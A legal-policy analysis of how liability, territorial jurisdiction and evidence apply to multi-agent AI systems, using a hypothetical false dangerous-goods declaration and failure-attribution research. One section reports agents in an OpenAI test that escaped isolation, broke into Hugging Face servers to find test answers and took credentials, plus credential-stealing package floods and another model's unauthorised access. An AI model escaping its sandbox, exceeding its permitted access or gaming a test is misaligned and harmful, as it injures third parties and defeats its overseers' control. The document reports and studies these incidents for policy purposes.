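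These proposals can be combined, but making more parties responsible can weaken each one's sense of responsibility. The DRCF's March 2026 research paper on agentic AI raised this "many hands" problem, and the law firm Ashurst summarises the risk as fragmented accountability across model providers, system providers and deployers. A legislature could reduce this risk by giving each party a different duty and naming one that must answer first. The orchestrator's operator is the strongest candidate for procedural safeguards because it can usually add them at the lowest cost. If a private individual runs an orchestrator for personal use, the company that put the software on the market is a better choice.

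### The false declaration under *Akamai* and under the EU roles

Under the *Akamai* test, B probably isn't responsible for D's filing unless a contract required D to file or B gave detailed instructions. One doubt about the contract was whether software could agree to D's terms without anyone at B knowing. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 partly resolves this doubt by preventing courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" took part in making it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

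B put its orchestrator into service to arrange work of this kind, so attributing the acceptance to B is quite plausible. If D's terms then obliged D to submit the declaration, the filing could count as B's act. By the same reasoning, the filing might also be attributed to A, which had contracted with B to get the paperwork done. The patent cases don't establish where such a chain of attribution would stop.

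Under the EU roles, a regulator would start by identifying the provider and deployer of each system, not by asking whose act the filing was. The table is based on the assumption that the example's rule covers everyone with a role in an unapproved filing. It also shows the result under a test of who had the power to prevent the filing.

| Company | *Akamai* test | EU role | Power to add the missing approval |
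|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only if B's act passes up the chain | Deployer of the shipping agent | Little, unless B offered an approval step |
| B | Only with a contract to file or detailed instructions | Provider of the shipping agent, and arguably deployer of D's | Yes |
| C | No | Provider of the model | No |
| D | Yes, it filed | Provider of the customs agent | Yes |

Both approaches cover D and differ mainly over B. The EU roles give B duties because it sells the shipping agent under its own name, however little it directs D. Under *Akamai*, B's responsibility depends on the details of a relationship that its software created in seconds, and B may not know whether it is responsible until a court rules.

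The two approaches also treat B's agreements differently. If the shipping agent were high-risk, Article 25 would require a written agreement between B and D, but any conditions B wrote into it could count against B under *Akamai*. For a company subject to both, complying with Article 25 would increase its risk under *Akamai*.

The EU Act's roles identify the companies, but the Act would impose almost nothing on them for this declaration. Preparing customs forms for cargo is probably not one of the eight sensitive areas, so neither B nor D would owe the high-risk duties even after December 2027. A national legislature could borrow the definitions for a rule about dangerous goods. If that rule bound both the provider of the orchestrating system and the company that files the declaration, it would cover B and D without any dispute over direction or control.

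Whichever approach a legislature chooses, transport law generally makes the shipper responsible for declaring dangerous goods correctly, even when an AI agent fills out the form.

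## Whether a location-of-benefit test can decide which country's AI safety rules apply

A legislature that has decided which companies are responsible must also decide whether its rules reach companies abroad. A rule that stops at the border lets customers buy from unregulated foreign suppliers, while a rule that covers every company in the world would apply mostly to companies with no connection to the country that made it. One way to draw the line is a location-of-benefit test, which places conduct where somebody receives or enjoys its result, wherever the machines are. The EU AI Act contains a similar test.

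### Three ways into the EU's rules

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* lists who has to comply. Three of its entries do most of the territorial work:

1. Providers that place an AI system or general-purpose model on the Union market, or put a system into service there, wherever they are based.
2. Deployers that have their place of establishment, or are located, in the Union.
3. Providers and deployers in other countries, if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

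Suppose a Canadian company sells a firm in Milan software that ranks job applicants. The Canadian company has placed a system on the Union market, and the Milan firm is a deployer in the Union. Now suppose the Milan firm instead sends the applications to an agency in Toronto, which runs them through its own software and returns a ranked list. The Act covers the Toronto agency because the Milan firm uses the output in the Union, even though nobody has sold or run a system there. *Recital 22*, in the Act's preamble, describes a similar arrangement and gives preventing circumvention as one reason for the rule.

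The output rule mentions only AI systems. Gardhouse and colleagues describe it as covering general-purpose models too, but the rule's wording doesn't support that. A developer that keeps its model off the EU market doesn't fall under the Act merely because text from the model ends up there, unless it also provides or deploys the system that produced the text.

### Does the use have to be intended?

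Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers output that "is used" in the Union, while Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used" there. Suppose a bank in Brazil emails an AI-written market report to its local clients, and one of them forwards it to an analyst in Lisbon, who relies on it. The analyst has used the output in the Union, but the bank never intended that. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital can't override them.

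The European Commission takes a position between the two in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). "Incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use in the Union should not by itself bring a foreign provider that doesn't sell there under the Act. The Act covers a foreign deployer that foresees the use of its output in the Union, but not one whose output arrives through channels it could neither foresee nor control. The Brazilian bank would probably fall outside the Act, though perhaps not if it had posted the report on an open website.

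These guidelines aren't binding, and they cover only the Act's transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. But the same words in Article 2 determine the scope of the whole Act, so the Commission would need a good reason to read them differently for the Act's other rules.

One of the Commission's examples shows that "use" is wider than "benefit". A company outside the EU makes an advertisement with an AI-generated deep fake of a celebrity, and it appears in the Union. The Act covers the company even though it makes its profit at home and the people who see the advertisement may not benefit from it and could be misled.

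### What connects a developer to California or New York

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, without mentioning where the training took place or where the customers are. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, applied only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". On that wording, the law would cover a developer in Texas once it made its model available to New Yorkers, and a developer in Manhattan even before it had any customers.

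State laws also face a constitutional objection. The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that this limits how each state may regulate that commerce. Opponents of state AI laws argue that a rule for the largest models effectively controls training and testing in every other state. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and listed unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce among the grounds.

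The objection became weaker after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Producers argued that the ban in practice dictated how farmers in states like Iowa raised pigs. The Supreme Court upheld the law and refused to strike down state laws merely because they have the practical effect of controlling business elsewhere. It distinguished an older case about a state law that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state.

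A Texas developer with customers in California is in roughly the position of the Iowa farmer, but the pork law restricts sales in California, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to report safety incidents regardless of what it sells there. A developer with no customers, staff or computers in California would have a much better case against SB 53. It could also rely on the presumption in California's courts that a state statute doesn't cover events outside the state unless the legislature clearly said so. Most of the large American developers have their headquarters in California, so this question may not come up soon.

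Like the pork rule, the EU's AI Act makes market access depend on how a company made its product, even if the company is abroad. Providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and under the Act's preamble this applies wherever they trained the model.

### The argument for following the benefit

The case for a location-of-benefit test has four premises:

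1. The benefit of an agent's work has a place that a regulator can find.
2. Companies that sell into a place can foresee its rules.
3. The place that gets the benefit is also the place with an interest in safety.
4. A company can't avoid the rule by moving its servers.

Tax authorities already locate customers from billing addresses and bank details, so finding the benefit is often easy. It gets harder when one party pays and another receives the result. If a German charity pays for an agent that reads X-rays for a clinic in Kenya, the charity achieves its purpose, the doctors get the reading and the patients get better treatment. American patent courts would count only what the system itself delivers, the reading, and so would choose Kenya. That choice seems right for a safety rule too, since a wrong reading would injure someone there.

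The claim about servers is also well supported. A company that sells to French customers cannot escape the EU Act by moving its computers from Dublin to Singapore. Japan's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Dwango*, although no statute addressed the point.

A company can still legitimately avoid a country's rules by keeping its product out of that country, which also keeps out most of the risk. Writing "not for use in the European Union" into the terms and then accepting any European who pays is less legitimate. The Commission's exception for unauthorised use could benefit companies that do this. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the company blocked European customers or only prohibited use in its terms.

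### Agents that go where nobody sent them

The premise that companies can foresee which rules apply is harder to defend when an agent picks its own contacts and tools. For example, a company in Brazil might tell its agent to find someone to translate a manual, and the agent might email a freelancer in Porto and negotiate a fee with her. Nobody at the company would have chosen Portugal or thought about Europe.

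The company could argue that it could not have foreseen any use of the agent's output in the Union. An EU regulator could reply that the company let its agent search the whole internet. The Commission treats someone who posts a deep fake on the globally accessible internet as having foreseen its use in the Union, and letting an agent write to strangers anywhere is similar. A court would have to decide whether the company needed to foresee use in Portugal specifically, or only that the agent would reach some country with its own rules. If the second is enough, anyone who deploys an unrestricted agent is subject to almost every country's law.

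The Commission's guidelines avoid this problem for one duty, which requires agents that deal with people to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Because a provider may not know in advance when its agent will meet a person, the guidelines call for the agent to identify itself whenever such a meeting is reasonably likely. The agent doesn't have to know where the person lives. This works because disclosure takes almost no effort and few countries would object to it. It wouldn't work for a rule that requires approval from a licensed professional in the country concerned.

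Calls between machines raise a different problem. If the Brazilian agent sends a query to a currency converter hosted in Ireland, the converter has literally used the agent's output in the Union. In the shipping example, B's orchestrator on Irish servers likewise used whatever D's customs agent sent back. If the output rule covered such uses, it would become a test of server location, and a company could fall under EU law because a tool it had never heard of happened to run in Dublin.

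A court would probably reject that reading, because the recital lists protecting people in the Union as an aim. The Commission has excluded back-end calls between AI systems from the duty to disclose if nobody intends the output to reach a person. But that exclusion applies only to that duty, and Article 2 has no similar general exception.

### When the harm falls where nobody benefits

The argument depends most on the premise that benefit and safety go together, which is also the weakest of the four. The premise holds fairly well for ordinary product safety. People who buy a car with bad brakes are among the most likely to crash in it, so the country where they buy it has a strong reason to inspect it. The EU AI Act borrows much of its structure from product law, and the premise is usually sound for a recruitment tool or a medical chatbot.

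A location-of-benefit test fails when the danger falls on people outside the transaction. In 2021 the container ship *X-Press Pearl*, registered in Singapore, caught fire off Sri Lanka while carrying nitric acid, and plastic pellets from its cargo washed up along the coast. Sri Lankan fishermen lost income whether or not they had any stake in the goods. A misdeclared shipment can cause the same kind of damage, and an exporter who saves an hour on the paperwork can't be relied on to protect people on a coast thousands of kilometres away.

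Cyberattacks separate benefit from harm even more sharply, because the victim never asked for the service. The catastrophes covered by California's frontier law, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, could also hurt many people who never used the model. The premise that benefit and harm occur in the same place is therefore least reliable for the harms that frontier safety laws are meant to prevent.

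A defender of the test could reply that a country with many customers has the most leverage. If the EU refuses a product, the company loses a large market, so it may adopt the European safeguard everywhere. But any protection this gives people outside the EU is a side effect. The EU wrote the output rule to protect people in the Union, and European regulators have little reason to spend money checking whether a French exporter's agent endangers people in Yokohama.

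The reply is stronger for the largest risks. If an AI system could start a pandemic or escape control altogether, every country would be in danger, including the ones that benefit, so any of them would have an interest in stopping it. The premise therefore holds for global disasters, but not for the many serious harms that are local.

### A model with no customers

A model in training has no buyers, and its output may never leave the laboratory, but the developer still benefits from testing it by learning what it can do. A location-of-benefit test would therefore place the benefit wherever the developer's researchers receive the results. That gives a clear answer if the company has one laboratory, but not if its researchers in San Francisco, London and Zurich are working on the same model test.

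The EU AI Act mostly does not apply to AI systems and models before they reach the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development at that stage, except for "testing in real world conditions". It separately excludes systems and models made solely for scientific research.

It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model before it goes on sale. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that some legal writers think the Act's duties apply throughout development if the developer means to sell the model in the EU, although regulators can't enforce them until it is released. On that view, the model's connection to the EU comes from its future customers, so a model that the developer never intends to sell would have no connection.

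American state law suits this case better. California's SB 53 applies to a developer that has begun training a large enough model, and the largest developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, whether or not anyone outside the company can use the model.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The models were supposed to work in isolated environments without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the isolation, communicated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. They obtained limited private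 data and credentials from servers in four regions that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" and wrote that no human had directed the agents' actions.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company was working with outside forensic specialists and had informed law enforcement. OpenAI connected the activity to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

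The agents behind most of the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on July 9, just before the break-in. The available tests point to different places:

| Test | Where it points | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Location of benefit | Wherever OpenAI's researchers used the results, probably California | Hugging Face received no benefit |
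| Output used in the Union | The EU, if any of the four regions was there | Nobody there used the output in the ordinary sense |
| Server location | OpenAI's test machines and Hugging Face's four regions | Several places, most of them unknown to the public |
| Place of harm | The United States, as Hugging Face's home, and possibly the four regions | Hugging Face's users are all over the world |
| Place of development | California, as OpenAI's home | Training may have run in another state or country |

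Under the benefit test, the rules that apply depend on the company whose agents caused the incident, not the company that suffered it. Even the benefit to OpenAI is hard to find. OpenAI reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answer because they wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they had found it. The extra work did not improve their scores.

The EU's output rule doesn't fit much better. The Act's definition of an AI system counts decisions that can influence "virtual environments" as outputs, so an instruction sent to somebody else's server could qualify. But it is odd to say that a company "uses" an attack on itself, and odder to say that this use was intended.

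### How the EU and California responded

European regulators have pursued the case anyway. The Commission's AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the office had asked companies for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. She didn't name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

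*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning the companies in late November.

The legal difficulty is the Act's exclusion for testing. Constantin reports that lawyers think it puts testing outside the Act, while MLex (2026) describes how it applies to an escaped model as unclear. The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI planned a trial inside one. But lawmakers are very unlikely to have meant the exclusion to cover breaking into another company's servers.

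Bastians and Herbosch instead start from the fact that OpenAI informed the AI Office of the incident. They argue that the most natural reason it had to do so is GPT-5.6 Sol. On their reading, because Sol was on the market and was involved, the duty to report extends to the whole incident, including the unreleased model. This makes the EU's reach depend on the model that played the smaller part. If all the agents had run on the research model, the same break-in would have had no such connection with the EU market.

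In May 2026, OpenAI's agents also flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report. Bastians and Herbosch also mention a June breach of an Australian government health portal, and note that OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported that one to the AI Office. Under a benefit test, Australia would have no claim over the breach of its own portal unless somebody in Australia benefited from the agents' work.

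California has the clearest territorial claim to the Hugging Face incident, but its law may not cover it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories to define a reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which would be difficult to establish here. A California executive order has since directed state agencies to recommend a definition that would include incidents like this one.

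### Adding the place of harm and the place of development

A legislature could keep the benefit test for ordinary products and add a rule based on where harm occurs. Bastians and Herbosch propose requiring developers to report an incident with a purely internal model if it has a foreseeable and substantial impact in the EU. Such a rule would protect people who bought nothing, and it fits the principle in international law that a state may regulate foreign conduct with substantial effects at home.

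Before the test, OpenAI could have foreseen that agents with hacking skills might reach somebody's servers if the isolation failed, but not whose servers or in which country. A rule about how to isolate a test has to apply before anyone knows where the harm will occur. The place of harm is therefore a poor basis for requiring precautions, though it is a sound basis for duties that begin after an incident, such as reporting it.

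A place-of-development test has strengths that a location-of-benefit test lacks. A developer knows which country its laboratory is in, and that country can send inspectors there while a model is being tested. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California make developers report incidents with any of their foundation models, including internal ones and those still in training. SB 53 currently covers only models above its computing threshold, and the public doesn't know whether the research model in the Hugging Face incident exceeded it.

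Developers can move training, though, so a rule tied only to the training site would let them choose their regulator, much as a server-location test does. A company might train a model in Texas, refine it in Norway and test it from London. A rule tied to the company's headquarters is harder to escape, because moving a headquarters and its staff is slow and expensive. But a government that gets jobs and tax revenue from a developer may be reluctant to restrain it, especially if most of the victims would be abroad.

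### When several countries claim the same act

If countries used all of these connections, a single test in San Francisco could fall under the rules of California, the EU and every country with an affected server. The burden on the company depends on the duty. A company can often satisfy several safety rules by following the strictest, and it can send much the same incident report to five regulators. The EU Act also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements, so one report may be enough.

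Fines are different because they add up. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. If ten countries copied that rule and each fined the same company the maximum for the same breach, the total would be 30% of a year's turnover. A small company like D, the customs company in the shipping example, can't follow the laws of fifty countries, so it might sensibly refuse foreign work altogether.

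Enforcing rules against foreign companies can also cause political conflict. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under its digital markets law, The Next Web reports. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the American government might treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on its commercial interests. A legislature can limit this conflict by claiming jurisdiction only over conduct with substantial and foreseeable effects, taking into account fines already paid elsewhere, and leaving the regulation of laboratory precautions to the home country if its rules are comparable.

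### Where the false declaration belongs

Under a pure location-of-benefit test, the false dangerous-goods declaration belongs to France, because A asked for the paperwork and received it there. Japan would have no claim, even though the mislabelled cargo is on its way to a Japanese port. The result changes if the approval rule has the same territorial scope as the EU AI Act:

| Connection | If the EU made the rule | If Japan made the rule |
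|---|---|---|
| Selling into the territory | Covers B, which sells to A | Covers none of the four, on the facts given |
| Deployer in the territory | Covers A | Covers none of the four |
| Output used in the territory | Arguably covers D | Covers D |

It is unclear whether an EU rule would cover D, because its customer was B, an American company, and it sent the form to Japan. But a dangerous-goods declaration normally names the shipper, so D's software probably processed A's French address even if nobody at D read it. Whether a company foresees what only its software has recorded is an open question, and it will matter more as agents do more of the work. It is fair to treat D as knowing the contents of a form that its own product fills in.

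Japan has a much stronger claim to apply its rules under the output rule than under a benefit test, because its customs system used the declaration and D deliberately sent it there. The output rule doesn't require anyone in Japan to have benefited, and it would let the regulator act before a fire. A legislature choosing a test for agents should therefore ask where somebody foreseeably uses or relies on the output, and should not consider benefit.

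B is harder for Japan to reach. B knew the destination from A's instruction, but its own system sent a request to an agent in Singapore. Japan would need to attribute D's filing to B or write a rule covering any company whose service foreseeably leads to a filing in Japan.

A port where the ship only stops on the way has a mislabelled container at its dock but no customer or document. To protect itself, it would have to rely on a rule based on harm or on its ordinary powers to inspect ships.

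## Proving which agent did what

In the shipping example, an EU rule might cover D because its software processed A's French address, and B might be responsible for D's filing because B's orchestrator sent one short message. The judges in *Akamai* could read Limelight's contract and welcome letter, but no person saw the exchange between B and D, so a regulator has only what the companies' systems recorded.

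### What a trace contains

A trace records which agent acted at each step of a task, on what instruction and with what result. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected full traces of 220 failed tasks. Each trace includes the original instruction, the set-up of the agents and the design of the system. For each step, it also includes the step number, the agent that acted, everything that agent received, what it produced, and the raw log of any tool it used.

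Many older log collections contain only the agents' outputs. Chen and colleagues gave an AI program the full traces, and it named the responsible agent in 66% of failures and the exact step in 30%. When they removed the agents' inputs and the background information, it named the agent in 54% and the step in 17%. Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failures from an earlier collection of output-only logs and judged that developers could not reliably locate the cause in at least 21% of them.

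In the shipping example, D's output is a form with false contents. Without the input, an investigator can't tell whether D's agent misread a correct description or copied a wrong one.

### What disappears between companies

The A2A protocol hides D's tools and plan from B, so each company can log only its own side of the task, and a regulator has to obtain both logs and match them. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this evidence fragmentation and describes two related problems. The decision is spread over several agents, and nobody can say which organisation owned it. The analysis is based on reasoning about system designs, not tests of real systems.

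Matching the logs may not be enough if they record too little. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) planted a wrong reference at one early step of simulated workflows, so that later steps worked correctly on the wrong record. Given the full trace, five AI models found the step where the error began in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

Zhu and Pu next cut the logs down to the general fields of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does. The models could still detect failed tasks almost perfectly, but they found the origin of the failure at most 0.5% of the time. Zhu and Pu read the standard conservatively, and a company can record more. But a regulator that requires only "a log in a standard format" could get one that is enough to prove a breach but not to identify who caused it.

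Instructions can also leave out information. Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, describes two engineers who pass an installation guide between their AI assistants. The guide omits the software versions it depends on, and it takes three round trips to discover this. Liu also tested how readily one AI model accepted a wrong claim from an earlier source. The model adopted the claim in 4.2% of cases when it could check it, and in 54.2% when it couldn't and the claim arrived first. Liu treats the result as exploratory because a check on the model's tool use failed. If the result holds up, a trace should also record whether D's agent could verify what B sent.

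### Can software find the step that went wrong?

Researchers call the search for the agent and step that caused a failure "failure attribution". The standard experiment is in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm had generated 126 of the systems. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have let the system succeed. The experts marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain and settled those by discussion.

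Zhang and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o look for the mistake in each log by reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time, or repeatedly picking the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent that made the mistake, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for identifying the step where it happened, but with only 14.2% accuracy.

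The best results of 2026 are much better. The program in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows the records of handoffs backwards, so that the model reads related steps together. It named the right agent in 69.6% of the same 184 failures and the right step in 46.2%, more than three times the 2025 figure for steps. The model had the correct answer to each task, whereas the 2025 figures average results with and without it. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) withheld the answers and had a model draw a graph of which agent's work fed into which, then search it. Its results over both kinds of system work out at about 69% for the agent and 47% for the step.

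| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best 2025 method for each column | 184, averaged over both kinds of system | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, whole log at once | Same 184 | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CoLFA | Same 184 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 with influence graphs | 125 short runs of generated systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 with influence graphs | 58 longer runs of the hand-built system | 63.8% | 29.3% |
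| GLM-5.3-Flash with CoLFA | 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Much of the improvement in identifying the agent comes from a newer model. Long logs, which a regulator would often have, remain difficult.

Some higher scores are misleading. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 91% accuracy in identifying the step at fault on one large benchmark, but 27% on failures that arose naturally. Much of the difference is probably due to how researchers made the large benchmark. They inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run if it then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identifies cues in that benchmark that can inflate a program's score. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always blaming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to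 96% of the time on their data.

A tool that identifies the right agent about seven times in ten can help an investigator decide where to look first. Its output would be weak evidence by itself, especially where a fine requires a high standard of proof, because average accuracy on a benchmark isn't the probability that D was at fault in this case. Two of Zhu and Pu's five models also named a single origin in every test case where the evidence could not distinguish between two possible origins.

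### The first mistake and the responsible company

Suppose A described its cargo as lithium batteries, B's orchestrator shortened this to "consumer electronics", and D's agent then chose the wrong hazard category. Zhang and colleagues would blame B's orchestrator, because its summary was the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame D's agent if it was supposed to check descriptions and the task was still recoverable, because they hold a later agent responsible for missing an error it had the job of catching. Both studies use the word "responsible", but they apply it according to different views of what each agent ought to have done.

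Neither definition identifies a person or company. An agent can have a developer, an operator, a supplier of the underlying model and a user, and a log that attributes an action to "the customs agent" doesn't show which of them is responsible. Liu argues that the law already attributes an automated agent's acts to a person, so only the evidence is in dispute. Liu is right that software isn't responsible for its own acts, but that principle doesn't determine which of these four parties is.

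Some failures have no single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently annotated 289 logs disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts their decision to start by writing code. The analysts therefore blame different steps, and both have good reasons.

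Omissions are even harder to attribute. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and found that only 66, or 11%, contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In most of the rest, the agent stopped too early, so the choice of which step to label decisive was a convention. Similarly, a trace can show that the approval in the shipping example never took place, but the rule determines when somebody should have asked for it.

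A regulator often doesn't need to find the root cause. If the rule requires D to have approval before filing, D broke it whether or not B's summary was wrong. The cause matters more for the size of the fine, B's defence that it took adequate precautions, and what the companies must fix.

### Identifiers, signed delegation and shared formats

Engineers are building parts of the infrastructure this evidence needs. Existing systems can give a program an identity it can prove to other programs. Blycha and colleagues list OAuth (a standard for granting a program limited access to an account), SPIFFE (which identifies running software), and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. Their proposed registry would also link each agent to one or more identified people or companies.

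The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Srinivasan, agent identity and authentication are a core research priority, and a NIST concept paper describes how existing identity standards could be adapted for multi-agent systems. NIST doesn't regulate companies, so its work will bind them only if a law or contract refers to it. A World Wide Web Consortium community group is also working on agent identity, and OpenTelemetry has published conventions for logging agents' actions and tool calls. Reid and colleagues still list agent identity standards, which other safeguards depend on, as a gap.

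Signed delegation would connect the identities. A digital signature marks a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message hasn't changed. A could sign a permission for B to arrange paperwork for one shipment to Japan, valid until Friday. B's orchestrator could sign a narrower permission for D to prepare a draft but not file it. D would present both permissions to the Japanese customs system, which could refuse a filing outside their terms.

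Each kind of record would help with a different part of the legal tests:

| Record | What it would help prove | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier tied to a company | Which company's agent took a step | That the registered company is genuine, or that nobody stole its key |
| Signed delegation | Who gave the instruction, and whether it set conditions or timing | That the signer had legal authority, or that the next agent obeyed |
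| Step-by-step log | Order of events, inputs, choices and tool calls | Why a company built the system that way |
| Cloud provider's region field | Where a model ran, for a server-location test | Where anyone controlled the task or benefited |
| Delivery and billing records | Who received the result, and roughly where | Where the harm fell |
| Receipt from the customs computer | That a filing reached Japan, and when | Whether a person approved it |

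A false identity defeats most of this. If a fraudster registers a customs agent under the name of a real Indian company, every signature will be valid but lead to the wrong business. Somebody has to verify the registrant's identity at registration, as banks do with new customers.

### Logs that a suspect keeps

D has the best record of its own conduct, but it also has the most reason to alter that record. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint of the previous entry, so if D later changes one entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. But D could still rebuild the whole chain or never log a damaging event.

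Copies held by other parties are more useful. In Liu's design, both sides record the exchange, and both must sign any decision that changes their agreement. Liu has a working system only for one person's own agents, and the exchange between strangers is still a design. In the shipping example, B and D would hold matching copies of the instruction, and the customs computer would hold its own copy of the declaration. B and D could still collude, but neither controls the customs copy.

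An accurate log can also be inadequate. Solozobov distinguishes evidence that a company followed a procedure from evidence that lets an outsider reconstruct a decision and judge whether it was sound. An entry reading "approval step completed" shows only that the company followed a procedure. To judge whether the approval was real, an investigator needs to know who gave it, what that person saw, and how long they looked at it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns engineers that a complete trace can be attached to the wrong explanation.

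### Requiring a record at each handoff

Srinivasan proposes that regulators make companies log every handoff between agents. Each log entry would identify the agent that acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. She also wants every agent in a chain to be traceable to a developer through a verifiable identity. By contrast, the EU's logging duties for high-risk systems apply to each provider's or deployer's own system.

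The list should also include the operator's name, which matters more than the developer's in a case like D's because the developer may not be the company that ran the agent. Adding the time and the processing region would help to locate the act. Zhu and Pu's results also suggest recording the agent's choices, such as the cargo category, and the table in which it looked up the code. When they removed the choices from their traces, no model found the origin in any case.

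Privacy is the most serious objection. Instructions to agents contain names, addresses, health details and private messages, and a duty to keep them for years creates a store that thieves and officials will want to read. Companies could keep only fingerprints of the messages, which would let an investigator confirm that a text was genuine but not recover it if both companies had deleted it. A better compromise is to keep a record of the agents' choices and delete the surrounding conversation after a short period. That record would have shown the change from "lithium batteries" to "consumer electronics".

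Trade secrets are easier to protect because a handoff record covers only what passed between B and D, which both companies already have. D's internal plan and prompts could stay on D's systems unless an authority ordered their disclosure. It is harder to decide whether B should learn which suppliers D uses further down the chain. D could give those names to a regulator and withhold them from B.

Reading logs is fairly cheap. The three experts in the 2025 experiment took about 84 hours over 184 failures, or under half an hour per failure. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that could process all 184 logs for about 16 cents and named the right agent in 68% of failures from the hand-built system. Building, securing and retaining compatible records is a bigger burden, particularly for a small supplier like D. A legislature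 could limit the duty to acts with serious consequences, such as dangerous-goods filings.

### Presuming facts against a company without a record

A legislature could instead let companies choose which records to keep, but presume facts against a company that can't produce any. A company could avoid this presumption by keeping a log, unlike Srinivasan's presumption against the orchestrator's developer.

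Courts already use similar rules for private claims. American federal courts may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company that lost them, but only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, lets courts presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered.

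The argument for a presumption is especially strong under the direction-or-control test. B's message to D is the evidence that could be used to hold B responsible for D's filing, so B benefits from deleting it unless there is some penalty. If a court presumed that a missing message contained detailed instructions, B would have a reason to keep the actual message.

The presumed fact has to be something the missing record would have shown. A gap in B's messages could support a presumption that B told D how and when to file, but not that B knew the cargo was dangerous. The presumption also has to be at least as bad for the company as the truth is likely to be, or a company with a damaging log still has reason to delete it. And it should apply only to companies that could have kept the record. A never had access to the exchange between B and D, so presuming anything against A because that exchange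 is missing would punish A for a gap in B's records. Where a fine counts as criminal, B must also have a fair chance to rebut the presumption.

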